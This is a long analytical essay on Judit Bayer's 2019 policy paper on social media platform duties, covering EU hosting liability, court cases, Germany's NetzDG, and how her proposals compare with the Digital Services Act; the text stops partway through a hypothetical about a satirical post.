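# Judit Bayer's "Between Anarchy and Censorship" (2019) and the duties of social media platforms

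## The law on platforms before the paper, 2000 to early 2019

*Between Anarchy and Censorship* (2019) is a policy paper by Judit Bayer, a Hungarian media lawyer, on what the law should require of social media companies. Bayer argued that these companies should not be legally liable for what their users post, but should have legal duties over how they rank, label and spread it. The paper is still of interest because the European Union's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, makes a similar distinction.

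Bayer had worked on the question for more than a decade. In 2006 she became the first Senior Research Fellow in Cyberlaw at Victoria University of Wellington, on a fellowship sponsored by the non-profit InternetNZ. There she wrote *Liability of Internet Service Providers for Third Party Content* (2007), which compared how several countries handled complaints about online material. Under notice-and-takedown, a company that receives a complaint must judge the material and remove it if it is illegal. Under notice-and-notice, the company forwards the complaint to the person who posted the material, so that the two sides can settle the dispute. Bayer scored each country's procedure from 1 to 3 on six qualities, including speed of removal, resistance to abuse and respect for free expression. Canada's notice-and-notice system averaged 2.67, level with the American copyright procedure, and the British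 rules, which implemented EU law, came last with 1.83. She called the numbers "purely symbolic", and the ranking depended on the criteria used, since Canada pulled ahead of the United States only when she dropped the criterion of finding the offender.

At that time Bayer proposed a harsher rule than notice-and-notice for social media sites such as MySpace and YouTube, under which a site that knew of illegal material and left it up would be liable as if it had provided the material itself. She argued that these sites invited particular kinds of content, often did not know who their users were, and were not indispensable, since a banned user could always set up a website. By 2019, however, she thought that exclusion from a platform as dominant as Facebook would substantially limit a person's chance of reaching an audience.

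In 2019 Bayer was professor of media law and international law at Budapest Business School. She wrote the paper as a fellow of ENGAGE II, a one-year programme that brought academics and campaigners from Central and Eastern Europe and neighbouring regions into EU policy debates. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, ran the programme with support from the Open Society Initiative for Europe and published the paper on 10 May 2019. Bayer was also scientific coordinator and editor of a larger study, the European Parliament's *Disinformation and propaganda* (2019), which had appeared ten weeks earlier. The study, written for the Parliament's civil liberties committee, examined how online disinformation affects democracy and the rule of law. Bayer, Bitiukova and colleagues (2019) left out unpaid trolling, conspiracy theories and hate speech to concentrate on narrower forms of disinformation.

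### The hosting exemption

Bayer started from the European Union's *Directive on electronic commerce* (2000), usually called the e-Commerce Directive, which member states had to write into their national laws by January 2002. Its Article 14 contains what lawyers call the hosting exemption.

A company that stores a user's illegal post is not liable for it as long as the company has no actual knowledge of the illegality. The test is stricter for damages claims, where the company can lose its protection merely by being aware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it must act "expeditiously" to remove the post or disable access to it in order to keep the exemption. The exemption does not apply where the user acts under the company's authority or control, and it does not prevent a court from ordering the company to end or prevent an infringement. A company that loses the exemption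 is not automatically liable, because its liability then depends on the ordinary national law of defamation, trade marks or any other area relevant to the post.

Article 15 also bans general monitoring duties, so member states may not require a host to monitor everything it stores or to search for illegal activity. They may order monitoring in a specific case, and recital 48 (one of the numbered explanations before the articles) leaves them free to require reasonable "duties of care" to detect and prevent certain types of illegal activity. The legislators did not specify where a duty to detect certain types ends and a general duty to monitor begins.

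The directive also left most of the procedure open. It did not define a valid complaint, set a deadline in hours or days, or give the person whose post was at stake a right of reply, although member states could add rules of their own. A host that received a complaint therefore had to guess what a court would decide. It risked having to pay if it wrongly left the post up, but removing a post by mistake usually meant losing only one among millions. Bayer made this criticism of the British version of the rules in 2007, under which a user could get a removed post restored only by suing.

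It was less clear whether social media companies could use the exemption at all. Recital 42 of the EU directive limited its exemptions to activity "of a mere technical, automatic and passive nature", in which the provider has neither knowledge of the information nor control over it. That description fits a company that rents out server space much better than it fits a social network, which selects and ranks posts for each user and sells extra reach. Bayer pointed out that services built on users' own publications spread only from about 2003, and concluded that the directive's narrow wording could not cover them.

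Bayer's reading is open to doubt. The full sentence in recital 42 describes giving access to a communication network and storing information temporarily to speed up transmission, which is what an internet access provider does. Recital 46 deals with hosting separately. It sets out only a duty to act on knowledge of illegal activity and does not use the word "passive". One could therefore argue that a host need not be passive at all, but the courts did not accept this argument.

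### Three cases and two courts

In *L'Oréal and Others v eBay* (2011, full text on BAILII), a British court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether eBay could rely on the hosting exemption when sellers on its site infringed L'Oréal's trade marks. The Court answered with a test of neutrality. An online marketplace can store offers, set the terms of its service, charge for it and give customers general information, and still keep the exemption. If it helps to optimise the presentation of particular offers, or promotes them, it has played an "active role" that gives it knowledge of those offers or control over them, and it loses the exemption for those offers.

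The judges left the British court to decide whether eBay had done this. Bayer reported that the ruling denied eBay the exemption, which goes further than the judgment does. She also wrote that the Court had not relied on Article 15 when it ruled out general monitoring, though the judgment cites that article on this point. Neither error much weakens her main complaint that the case left the legal position of platforms unclear.

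Under the test, a social network perhaps plays an active role in nearly everything it shows, because ranking promotes some posts over others. It would then have no exemption for any of it. But software does the ranking, and no employee needs to know what a given post contains. Bayer raised this difficulty about eBay itself, arguing that its help to sellers was an automated service, open to any customer, and did not give the company actual knowledge of the goods. On that view, a network that promotes a post to ten million people has the same protection as a company that merely stores it.

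The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is not an EU body, applies the European Convention on Human Rights. It therefore considered whether holding a website liable for its readers' comments violated freedom of expression.

In 2006 Delfi, one of the largest news portals in Estonia, ran an article about a ferry company, and readers posted threats and insults against the company's owner in the comments. Delfi removed the offending comments, about 20 in all, as soon as it heard of them, according to Strasbourg Observers (2015), a blog about the European Court of Human Rights. WAN-IFRA, the news publishers' association, reported that they had been up for some six weeks by then. The Estonian courts rejected Delfi's argument that its role was merely technical, passive and neutral, and ordered it to pay €320 in damages (Bayer's paper calls this a fine). In *Delfi AS v. Estonia* (2015),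 the European Court of Human Rights found no violation of freedom of expression, by 15 votes to two according to the Council of Europe's *Grand Chamber judgment*, an official notice of the ruling.

Eight months later the same court reached the opposite conclusion in a Hungarian case. In February 2010 MTE, a self-regulatory body of Hungarian internet companies, had published an article criticising the business practices of two real estate websites, and the news portal Index had copied it. Anonymous readers posted vulgar comments on the MTE and Index sites, and the Hungarian courts held both organisations liable for them. According to Voorhoof (2016), a media law scholar at Ghent, the Strasbourg court found that the Hungarian courts had violated the right to freedom of expression.

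The two cases differed mainly in the comments. Media Defence's *European Court clarifies intermediary liability standard* explained that the judges distinguished *Delfi* because it had involved "clearly unlawful speech", meaning hate speech and incitement to violence. That distinction is sensible for a court to draw years afterwards, but less useful to a website operator, who has to decide on the day whether a comment is clearly unlawful or only rude. Wolters Kluwer's *MTE v Hungary*, a commentary on a legal blog, welcomed the result but found that it did little to remove the uncertainty.

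Bayer thought that the websites should have relied on the e-Commerce Directive instead of freedom of expression. But Delfi had already made a very similar argument in the Estonian courts and lost. The Strasbourg court was not the right court for this argument either, because it does not rule on the meaning of EU law.

By 2018 European institutions at least agreed on the general principle. The Council of Europe recommended that states should not hold intermediaries liable for content they merely transmit or store, provided they act quickly once they know it is illegal. In the same year the EU revised its broadcasting rules and confirmed that video-sharing platforms could use the liability exemptions in the E-Commerce Directive. Bayer called these promising signs, but neither measure settled the legal position of social networks that were not mainly video services.

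### Germany's Network Enforcement Act

Germany meanwhile tried to speed up removal with the Network Enforcement Act of 2017 (NetzDG), which covered social networks with at least 2 million registered users in the country. Networks had to remove posts that broke any of the existing sections of the German Criminal Code listed in the Act, within 24 hours of a complaint if the post was "manifestly illegal" and within seven days in other cases. They also had to run a transparent complaints procedure and publish reports on it. Fines could reach €50 million, depending on which duty a company had neglected. In Bayer's reading, the law could be based on the duties of care that recital 48 of the E-Commerce Directive permits.

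NetzDG set the deadlines that the directive lacked, which strengthened the existing incentive to remove too much. A network now risked a very large fine for leaving illegal posts up but faced no matching penalty for taking lawful ones down. This was Bayer's main objection, and the reason she preferred to give notice-and-notice a larger role.

In January 2018, the day after the law took effect, Facebook removed an anti-migrant post by the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland. The satirical magazine *Titanic* then published a parody that reused the post's most contested word, *Barbarenhorden* ("hordes of barbarians"), and temporarily lost its account. Bayer took this as a clear signal that the law's operation was "not without ambiguity", and the incident supports little more than that. A hurried moderator is likely to misjudge satire, but this was a temporary suspension of one account.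 Social networks also remove posts under their own rules, so the incident alone cannot show that the law caused the suspension.

There was better evidence that people abuse complaint systems generally. Samantha Bradshaw and Philip Howard of Oxford University, whose 2018 survey of political manipulation Bayer cited, found that human and automated accounts had mass-reported legitimate users and posts in Armenia, China, Ecuador and Russia. The platforms suspended the targets, even if they later reinstated them. Evidence from the United States went back further. In 2007 Bayer had collected cases in which copyright owners used software to search for infringements and sent the resulting notices without any human check. Some notices targeted book reviews and works that were free for anyone to use. The Church of Scientology had sent Google dozens of demands to remove links to critical sites. Hardly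 any users contested removals, although American law allowed them to.

These findings make over-removal under NetzDG likely, but they do not measure it. American copyright law pushed companies to remove material more or less automatically, whereas a network in Germany was supposed to review the post first and had a week for hard cases. Finding out how often the networks erred would have required checking a sample of removed posts against the Criminal Code. The networks' own reports were not much help. Bayer wrote in 2019 that, despite the duty to report, little was known about what people complained of, what the networks removed and how they decided. For the same reason, the law's defenders could not show that the networks were removing the right posts.

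### The voluntary codes and Cambridge Analytica

The EU preferred voluntary codes, which the e-Commerce Directive had encouraged from the start. Under the 2016 Code of Conduct on Countering Illegal Hate Speech Online, companies agreed to deal with reports of hate speech. Four rounds of evaluation by early 2019 showed a steady rise in the share of reported material that companies removed, but this was an improvement only if the complaints were justified. About a third of reports still received no feedback, and the evaluations did not explain why companies removed some posts and kept others.

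The Code of Practice on Disinformation, of September 2018, dealt with mostly legal material, so a removal rate would have been the wrong measure of its success. The companies made some firm commitments to distinguish advertisements from editorial content, which most countries' laws already required. On political issue advertising and automated accounts, they promised little more than "reasonable efforts". The Sounding Board, a panel convened to comment on the draft, unanimously found "no common approach, no clear and meaningful commitments, no measurable objectives" and no means of enforcement, and it declined to call the result self-regulation. In its first review, in January 2019, the European Commission noted some achievements but said that much remained to be done.

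The best-known scandal in the field by this time concerned personal data rather than illegal posts. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of about 87 million Facebook users without their consent. The data went into psychological profiles, which political campaigns used to choose who should see which messages. It is uncertain whether this changed anyone's vote, and Bayer accepted that the effect of online manipulation on democracy had not been scientifically proven.

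The affair fell almost entirely outside the law described so far. A user who saw one of the targeted messages might have found nothing illegal to report, and Facebook could have answered every complaint within 24 hours without solving the problem. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which applied from May 2018, covered the misuse of the data. Bayer found no comparable set of legal duties for how platforms choose which users see which content.

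## What the paper argued and proposed in May 2019

Bayer set out to define the duties of social media platforms, starting with what the companies do. A newspaper editor decides what goes into the paper, including small advertisements and readers' letters, and is responsible for all of it. A social media company neither writes nor edits its users' posts, so she thought it should not be responsible for them in the same way. But its software determines which people see a post and how many. She considered this power over public debate great enough to justify regulation.

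Germany had responded to the power of platforms with NetzDG, a law that made them delete illegal posts. Bayer objected that a state may restrict speech only by law and only as far as a legitimate aim in a democratic society requires, and that only courts may enforce the restriction. A company that deletes posts for fear of a fine gives the user none of these protections. She called this "outsourcing censorship", because the state avoids the burden of judging speech and the user never gets a hearing. She also complained that the office supervising NetzDG reported to the justice minister instead of being independent of the government.

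Because courts could not cope with the number of disputes, Bayer suggested that complaints commissions or press boards, which media authorities already ran in some member states, could decide first, with a right of appeal to a court. This is more realistic than sending every case to court, but it weakens the constitutional objection to NetzDG. On this view, the law mainly lacked an independent decision-maker and a way for the user to reply.

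Bayer also objected that deletion misses much of the harm. Someone with many automated accounts, or bots, can flood a discussion with irrelevant or false posts. A group of users can attack a person until that person stops posting. In such cases, as with the targeted messages in the Cambridge Analytica affair, there may be nothing illegal to delete. She concluded that the law should regulate how the companies themselves design their ranking software, handle personal data, deal with advertisers and amplify some posts at the expense of others.

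### How amplification works

Most amplification comes from ranking. According to *Bridging Systems* (2023), a paper on how ranking could reduce social division, most social media software picks from a large pool the items most likely to attract clicks, likes, comments and shares. These reactions are often a fair guide to what people want, but selecting for them also encourages people to produce misleading or outrageous material. Bayer put it more harshly, saying the purpose was to make the service addictive so that users spend more time on it. Predicting what will hold a person's attention requires data about that person, which advertisers also use to choose their audience.

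Users can also pay for reach. Bayer saw some good in this, since a small company or charity can boost a post for very little money. In elections, however, paid reach favours the candidate with the larger budget. Citing the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, she added that a campaign could change turnout by encouraging only certain people to vote. Professional campaigns can combine paid reach with personal data and large numbers of accounts, and an ordinary person's spontaneous post cannot compete with them.

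Bayer describes several activities that call for different remedies. A company chooses how to rank posts and sells advertising, but outsiders run most of the bots. In one of her examples, people in India died after false rumours spread through private WhatsApp groups. Users forwarded those messages to each other, so a duty to rank posts neutrally would have made no difference.

In criticising NetzDG, Bayer also remarked that users see material almost exclusively from their online friends and can always silence a feed they dislike. The first claim is not true of feeds that recommend posts by strangers, and it described YouTube poorly even in 2019. It is also hard to reconcile with her own account of bots and targeted advertising. Silencing a feed does not help the victim of a false accusation, because everyone else can still read the accusation.

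Bayer had no scientific proof of social media's effect on democracy, so she relied on the precedent of broadcasting. Lawmakers had regulated television more strictly than newspapers partly because it had a "pervasive effect" on its audience. They had also restricted violent programmes to protect young people, although researchers still disputed whether such programmes did any harm. The precedent shows that lawmakers need not wait for proof, but some of her proposals need more evidence than others. Labelling advertisements imposes little burden and is useful even if advertising rarely changes a vote. Only a much more serious and better-documented harm would justify checking every user's identity.

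### Immunity with notice-and-notice

The paper's summary numbers nine recommendations, although the sixth only introduces the last three. Bayer began by proposing that the EU add a new legal category, the platform provider, to the e-Commerce Directive. It would cover services on which other people share content and communicate, from Facebook to eBay and Tinder. A separate law would set out the duties of these providers, including foreign companies that served people in the EU. She rejected further voluntary codes because she thought the companies had already done as much as their commercial interests allowed. She also decided against simply extending the EU's broadcasting rules, since few of them would fit and social networks had more in common with other platforms than with television.

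The new category would keep an immunity from liability for users' content, similar to the hosting exemption, but add notice-and-notice to the existing removal procedure. Bayer took her models from Britain and Canada.

Section 5 of the UK's *Defamation Act 2013* gives website operators a defence when someone complains about a user's post. The UK government's *Complaints about defamatory material posted on websites* (2014) explains the procedure. If the complainant already knows enough about the author to sue, the operator has the defence without doing anything. Otherwise it must forward the complaint to the author within 48 hours, not counting weekends and public holidays. The author has until midnight at the end of the fifth day to reply. An author who wants the post to stay up must give the operator a full name and postal address, but can refuse to share them with the complainant. In that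 case the post stays up, and the complainant needs a court order to obtain the details. If the author cannot be reached, does not reply or withholds the name and address from the operator, the operator must remove the post to keep the defence.

The Canadian procedure deals with copyright. Under the Government of Canada's *Copyright Act* (1985), as amended in 2012, an internet company must forward a copyright owner's notice to the user and keep records that identify the user for six months, or for a year if the owner sues. These provisions do not require the company to remove anything, but it can owe between 5,000 and 10,000 Canadian dollars if it fails to forward the notice or keep the records.

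Bayer described the British and Canadian systems as one, in which the company forwards the complaint to the post's author if it can and otherwise removes the post. That is roughly the British rule, which is much harder on the author than the Canadian one. Someone who wants to silence an anonymous critic can send a complaint and hope that the critic misses the email or is afraid to give a name. The British rule gives the author a chance to reply, which NetzDG did not guarantee, but it is still open to the kind of abuse Bayer wanted to prevent.

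The Canadian system had problems too. Bayer reported that people claiming to own copyrights used the notices to press users into paying settlements, until Parliament changed the law. She treated the 2012 act that created the system and the 2018 bill that amended it as the same law. The Canadian law professor Michael Geist welcomed the change in *No more settlement demands* (2018) but noted that it set no penalty for sending such demands. The change only freed internet companies from having to forward them, so users still depended on the companies to check each notice.

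There is little sign that the British procedure, which Bayer called well designed, worked in practice. In Inforrm's *Defamation Act 2013* (2020), lawyers at the firm Brett Wilson wrote that very few websites seemed to use it and that they knew of no reported case in which anyone had relied on it at a hearing. They found it "complicated and onerous" and noted that operators often had other defences. The low take-up leaves hardly any evidence that the procedure helps people settle disputes, but for these reasons it does not prove that the idea is bad. The Law Commission of Ontario's *Defamation Law in the Internet Age* (2020) recommended a similar procedure, in which platforms would pass on defamation complaints and take down the material if its publisher did not respond.

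Bayer acknowledged that notice-and-notice might be too slow. She would therefore have allowed notice-and-takedown for "manifestly" illegal posts, preferably with added safeguards for free expression. Platforms would still be the first to decide which posts are manifestly illegal, so her proposal would reduce the number of legal judgments that companies make but not eliminate them.

### Neutrality, diversity and trustworthy sources

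Bayer wanted the law to forbid platforms from favouring or demoting posts because of the opinions they express. She argued that users already expected this neutrality of social networks, but no law required it, and a company's good intentions might change with its owner. A platform for Catholics or gay people could still serve its own community if it was open about doing so. She was less clear about which other platforms the rule would bind, since her list of proposals applies it to all platform providers but the preceding discussion recommends it only for those above a certain size.

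It is also unclear what neutral ranking would be. Phillips-Brown (2023), in *Algorithmic neutrality*, argues that a completely neutral search engine is impossible. One page may be more informative than another but cover a less well-known example, and there is no single correct way to weigh these qualities. Designers must therefore rely on some further value. They can keep political values out of the decision, which is close to what Bayer asked for. But Phillips-Brown points out that software that favours well-known subjects will still push a small party down the results. Bayer did not specify whether her ban covered only deliberate favouritism or also unintended effects like this.

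Bayer combined neutrality with a duty to offer users different views, because she believed that personalised selection had reduced the diversity of what people see. The research on this is mixed. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) covers work that found YouTube's recommendations reinforced users' political beliefs, and other work that found they moved users with strong views towards moderate material after about 30 videos. On Facebook, people's own choices limited the political news they saw more than the ranking did. Bayer herself cited research suggesting that people who take part in several networks are less polarised, and noted that most users belonged to more than one.

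To show people a wider range of opinions, the software must identify the opinion in each post and promote some posts because of it. It is then not neutral between viewpoints, though it can still be fair if it applies the same rule to every opinion. Bayer's best answer was to let users decide. Companies would explain the principles behind their ranking, in a form as simple as icons, and users could accept or reject them. Users would also set how much diversity they wanted with a slider. Companies would have to tell users when they changed the software or experimented with it.

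Trustworthiness is harder to reconcile with neutrality. In one place Bayer proposed it as an option that would let users choose to see more of what independent news organisations found reliable. Elsewhere she wanted dominant platforms to give preference to high-quality sources that fact-checkers or credibility indices had approved, which would be a duty about content even if somebody outside the company did the rating.

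Such a duty could also have very unequal political effects. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, studied Community Notes on the social network X, where users write corrections to misleading posts. X shows a correction only if users who normally disagree rate it as helpful. Among 19,569 corrections that passed this test, about 70% concerned posts by Republicans and 30% posts by Democrats, although Democrats posted more in a random sample. The study covers only English-language posts and American parties, but it suggests that a procedure with no built-in political preference can affect one side much more than the other. Bayer's neutrality rule would probably forbid the preference for trustworthy sources that she also proposed if it covered unequal effects. A rule covering only intentions could coexist with that preference,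 but a regulator would struggle to prove a breach.

The only drawback Bayer listed for this group of proposals was that they would moderately restrict the companies' freedom to provide services. She thought the need for a diverse public debate justified this restriction. She did not discuss the conflict between her aims.

### Dominant platforms

People join a social network largely because other people are already on it, so a new competitor has little chance. Bayer therefore proposed stricter merger control and a duty of interoperability, under which users of one network could communicate with users of another. Interoperability could make it easier to leave Facebook without losing one's contacts. It would also spread personal data across more companies, and she did not explain how to protect data shared this way.

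Where a company remained dominant, Bayer wanted to impose public service duties like those of "common carriers" or public broadcasters. A common carrier, such as a telephone company, must serve everybody whatever they say, whereas a public broadcaster has to select programmes for quality and balance. Bayer did not choose between the two models. The common carrier model fits her principle that platforms should stay out of content, while the public broadcaster model fits her preference for reliable sources.

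### Advertisements and the identity of speakers

Bayer proposed requiring platforms to mark all advertisements clearly, including posts that users had paid to boost. Buyers of political advertisements would have to publicly name themselves and anyone they were buying for. The duty would fall first on the advertiser and then on the platform. Bayer thought it reasonable to hold platforms to a higher standard for advertisements than for ordinary posts, since they approve advertisements before showing them and earn money from them. She also wanted to limit artificial methods of spreading political advertisements.

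Deciding what counts as political is difficult. Bayer warned that labelling posts by topic would endanger free expression, because a joke or an emotional tweet may have a political meaning that only local people understand. She preferred to identify the speaker, such as a party or politician. But she also wanted to cover advertisements about public issues, which a company can recognise only by their topic. She acknowledged the objection that platforms might start to police ordinary citizens' political posts, but did not answer it.

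Bayer's most controversial proposal was to check users' identities, because labelling speakers requires knowing who they are. She divided users into three groups, with stricter checks for each successive group: private individuals, people and organisations acting professionally, and professional users whose work affects public issues or fundamental rights, such as political parties. She would have preferred not to check private individuals, but feared that owners of fake accounts would then pose as private users. She therefore recommended at least a light check, for example through the EU's electronic identification system.

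Bayer used the term "influencers" broadly to include politicians, public authorities, campaign groups and anyone who regularly reached a large audience on public issues. Platforms would identify influencers through self-declarations, reports from other users and follower counts, and label them. They would also label bots and invented personalities such as Lil Miquela, a fictitious model with 1.5 million followers on Instagram. Bayer left open whether the law should ban artificial accounts altogether.

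Bayer acknowledged that identity checks might frighten people who held minority views or criticized the government, especially in illiberal states. She replied that the danger came from poor data protection, not from sorting users into categories, and that a planned EU privacy law would help. She added that public figures already had to accept more scrutiny than others. She also argued that identity checks would not be "the tipping point", because social media companies already failed to keep personal data secure and autocratic governments already spied on their opponents.

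These replies are not convincing enough. If the scheme's safety depends on good data protection, the companies' poor protection of data is a reason to doubt it. Secret surveillance takes effort, and a company's file of verified names would make a critic easier to find. The comparison with public figures fits a minister better than an anonymous blogger who has gained a large audience by exposing corruption. A platform could verify people and still let them publish under pseudonyms, as eBay did in Bayer's example. This would protect them from other users, but not from a government that could order the company to hand over their names.

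The case for labelling bots, parties and companies is considerably stronger. Bayer was right that distinguishing between kinds of speaker restricts speech less than distinguishing between opinions. Labelling organisations and automated accounts would bring much of the benefit without checking every private person.

### Personal data and supervision

Bayer compared social media companies with doctors and lawyers, who hold sensitive information about their clients but may not exploit it for their own profit. The General Data Protection Regulation let companies use personal data for direct marketing unless the person objected. She wanted to reverse this for targeted advertising, so that companies would need users' consent first. At the very least, nobody should target people using sensitive data, such as their religion or political opinions, without that consent. Under her proposal, users could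 also find out which of their data a platform used to select content, and exclude some of it. They would state their choice once in their browser to avoid repeated requests.

These rules directly address Cambridge Analytica's methods and do not require anyone to judge a post, so they fit her general argument. Under one of them, platforms would monitor their services for illegal activity that endangered personal data. This would be consistent with the rest of the paper if it meant checking which outside companies extracted data, but if it meant reading users' posts and messages, it would come close to the general monitoring that she opposed.

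Bayer wanted independent authorities to enforce all these duties. Existing bodies for data protection, elections, consumer protection, competition and telecommunications could share the work, or the EU could consider a new authority. She did not settle who would be responsible for ranking, or what penalties companies would face for breaking the new rules. The choice of authority matters most for the neutrality rule, since officials would have to decide whether a platform was favouring one side. A government that controls its regulators could use that power to demand more favourable treatment for itself.

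## How the Digital Services Act compares with her proposals

Several rules in the Digital Services Act (DSA) closely resemble Bayer's proposals, but there is no evidence that her paper influenced them. Web searches turn up no EU document that cites *Between Anarchy and Censorship*, though one may exist, since the preparatory papers run to hundreds of pages. In the introduction to its *Impact Assessment* (2020), which compared options for the new law, the European Commission pointed to three European Parliament reports, the conclusions of the member states' governments and nearly 3,000 responses to a public consultation. The disinformation study that Bayer edited had a more direct route to legislators, because a parliamentary committee had commissioned it. Legal scholars still cite that study, as in *The European Constitutional Way to Address Disinformation*, but this does not show that it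 changed the law.

Similar ideas were common in 2019. In March, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, called for new internet rules in an article for the *Washington Post*. Bartóki-Gönczy, in *Regulation of Social Media Platforms in the European Union*, cites the article alongside a French government report of the same year. That report followed a study of how Facebook moderated content, and recommended that an independent authority supervise the companies' systems instead of judging individual posts. The British government's Online Harms White Paper, published in April, proposed a legal duty of care for platforms, enforced by a regulator. The Transatlantic Working Group, a panel of former officials, academics and company representatives, began meeting early that year and also came to favour rules on transparency and accountability. Bakalis and Hornle (2019) described how European law was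 moving from the removal of reported posts towards proactive duties.

The Commission could also build on its own recommendation of March 2018, which Bayer cited and which had already asked companies to tell users about removals and let them object. The DSA includes neither of the proposals more particular to Bayer, notice-and-notice and a legal duty of neutrality. This pattern is roughly what one would expect if she and the EU had drawn on the same debate independently.

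The European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation on a Single Market For Digital Services* (2020) on 15 December 2020. Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 20 January 2022, by 530 votes to 78 (Agence Europe, *MEPs adopt Christel Schaldemose's report on 'DSA' proposal*), and approved the final text on 5 July, by 539 votes to 54 (European Parliament, *Digital Services Act*, 2022). The Council, which represents the national governments, approved that text in October (Council of the European Union, 2022), and the DSA entered into force on 16 November 2022. The largest services had to comply four months after the Commission designated them, so the first group's deadline was in late August 2023. The DSA has applied in full since 17 February 2024.

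| Bayer's proposal in 2019 | Digital Services Act | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity for users' posts, no general monitoring | Articles 6 and 8 | Close |
| New legal category for platforms | Article 3 defines online platforms as a kind of hosting service | Partial |
| Notice-and-notice | Articles 16, 17 and 20: removal procedure with reasons and appeal | No |
| Viewpoint neutrality | Article 14: fair enforcement of a platform's own rules | No |
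| Explained ranking, with choices for users | Articles 27 and 38 | Close, but weaker |
| Labelled advertisements with named buyers | Articles 26 and 39 | Close |
| Consent before targeting by sensitive data | Article 26: complete ban for advertisements | Stricter |
| Identity checks for all users | Article 30: traders on marketplaces only | No |
| Independent supervision | Articles 49 and 50, but the Commission supervises the largest | Partial |

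### Immunity and neutrality

Article 6 of the DSA repeats the hosting exemption almost word for word, and Article 8 repeats the ban on general monitoring. The DSA defines an online platform as a hosting service that also spreads users' information to the public, whereas Bayer wanted a separate category. This makes little difference to liability, because her category would have had much the same immunity. But the DSA's definition requires a potentially unlimited audience, so it would not normally cover the private WhatsApp groups in her Indian example.

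Legislators also addressed whether a company that ranks posts still qualifies for the exemption, a question the eBay case had left open. Under recital 22, recommending content based on users' profiles is not enough to show that a company has specific knowledge of anything illegal. The EU's Court of Justice had taken the same view of YouTube in 2021. Under Article 7, a company does not lose the exemption merely because it searches for illegal content voluntarily and in good faith. This settles much of the uncertainty Bayer complained about, mostly in the companies' favour.

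The DSA has no general deadline like the 24 hours or seven days in NetzDG, most of which Germany repealed in May 2024. The DSA instead requires companies to handle complaints in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner". Slower decisions should reduce hasty removals, though a victim of threats may wait longer for help.

Article 14 of the Act comes closest to viewpoint neutrality. It requires a company that restricts posts under its own rules to do so objectively and proportionately, with regard to freedom of expression and media pluralism. This covers restrictions such as removal or demotion, but does not directly cover a decision to promote one party's posts, which Bayer's rule would have forbidden. On a very large online platform, such favouritism would probably count as a risk to elections, which the company must assess and reduce. A regulator could then act against an obvious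 case without defining neutral ranking. The Act also does not require platforms to show users a variety of opinions.

### Ranking and advertisements

Under Article 27, platforms must explain in their terms and conditions which criteria matter most in their recommender systems, and why. If a platform offers several ways of ranking posts, users must be able to switch between them easily. Only very large platforms have to offer an alternative ranking, and it must not use profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. Small companies are exempt from most of the rules for platforms.

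The Digital Services Act falls short of the icons and diversity slider that Bayer proposed, and few people will look for an explanation in the terms and conditions. A feed without profiling does not have to be varied or reliable either, since it could show everyone the most popular posts, including the outrageous ones.

The rules on advertisements are much closer to her proposal. Article 26 requires platforms to label each advertisement, name the person or organisation it is shown for and whoever paid for it, if different, and explain the main criteria used to choose who sees it. Boosted posts count, because the definition covers anything a platform promotes for payment. Very large platforms must also keep each advertisement in a public, searchable archive until a year after it last appeared, along with the number of people it reached.

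Article 26 goes further than Bayer by banning platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as religion or political opinions, even with the user's consent. For other targeted advertising, the DSA does not introduce the general consent requirement she wanted, though it bans showing minors advertisements based on profiling.

### Identity and supervision

The DSA requires identity checks only for traders who sell to consumers through online marketplaces. Before a trader can use the service, the marketplace must obtain a name, address, payment details and identity document or electronic identification. This resembles the eBay example in Bayer's paper, but nothing similar applies to ordinary users or politicians. Parliament's amendments of January 2022 included a right to use digital services anonymously, according to a parliamentary press release reproduced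 in ComplexDiscovery's *Content Assessment*, but the final law does not contain that right.

The DSA requires platforms to give influencers a way to declare that a post is commercial, and then to label the post. Bayer's category also included political parties, public authorities and campaign groups, which the DSA does not require platforms to label as such.

National regulators must act "with complete independence" and take no instructions from governments or companies. This meets Bayer's objection to the German office that supervised NetzDG. However, the European Commission is the main supervisor for very large platforms, and it also proposes laws and has its own political priorities. Tech Policy Press' *The European Commission's Approach to DSA Systemic Risk is Concerning* warned that politics might therefore affect the Commission's judgments about risks to public debate. The Commission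 can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, and the company can challenge the decision in court.

### Risk assessments, audits and data

Some of the DSA's most ambitious rules are not in Bayer's paper. Under Article 34, a very large platform must assess the systemic risks of its service every year, and before it introduces any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public debate, public health, minors and users' wellbeing. The platform must consider how ranking, advertising, moderation and its use of personal data contribute to the risks, and whether people are manipulating the service with fake or automated accounts. Article 35 then requires it to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce the risks, such as changing its recommender system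 or no longer showing certain advertisements.

This approach can address Bayer's example of bots flooding a discussion with irrelevant posts, even though each post may be lawful. Enarsson, in *Countering 'Lawful but Awful' Disinformation Online*, sees it as the EU's way of addressing harmful but legal material without censoring content. But a company can reduce a vaguely defined risk by demoting lawful posts. Allen, in *The Digital Services Act*, argues that the law may encourage companies to remove even truthful and harmless material. This concern resembles Bayer's objection to NetzDG, but the DSA sets no penalty for leaving up a particular lawful post, and Article 35 requires companies to consider how their measures affect fundamental rights.

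Outsiders can check some of this work. Very large platforms must pay for an independent audit every year. If the result is not fully positive, they have a month to explain how they will follow the auditor's recommendations or why they will not. Article 40 lets researchers apply to a national regulator for access to a company's internal data to study systemic risks. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect the data. The company can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger security or trade secrets.

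The DSA also addresses the secrecy about removals that Bayer criticised under NetzDG. Platforms must send the reasons for their decisions, without personal data, to a public database run by the Commission. They must also report the possible error rate of their automated moderation.

### A satirical post under three procedures

Suppose a magazine posts a lawful parody of a far-right party, and 500 of the party's supporters agree to report it as hate speech.

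Under the basic notice-and-takedown procedure, the company's safest course is to remove the parody. The e-Commerce Directive gave the magazine no right to be told why the parody was removed or to appeal, so the magazine might have had to go to court, perhaps long after the parody was topical.

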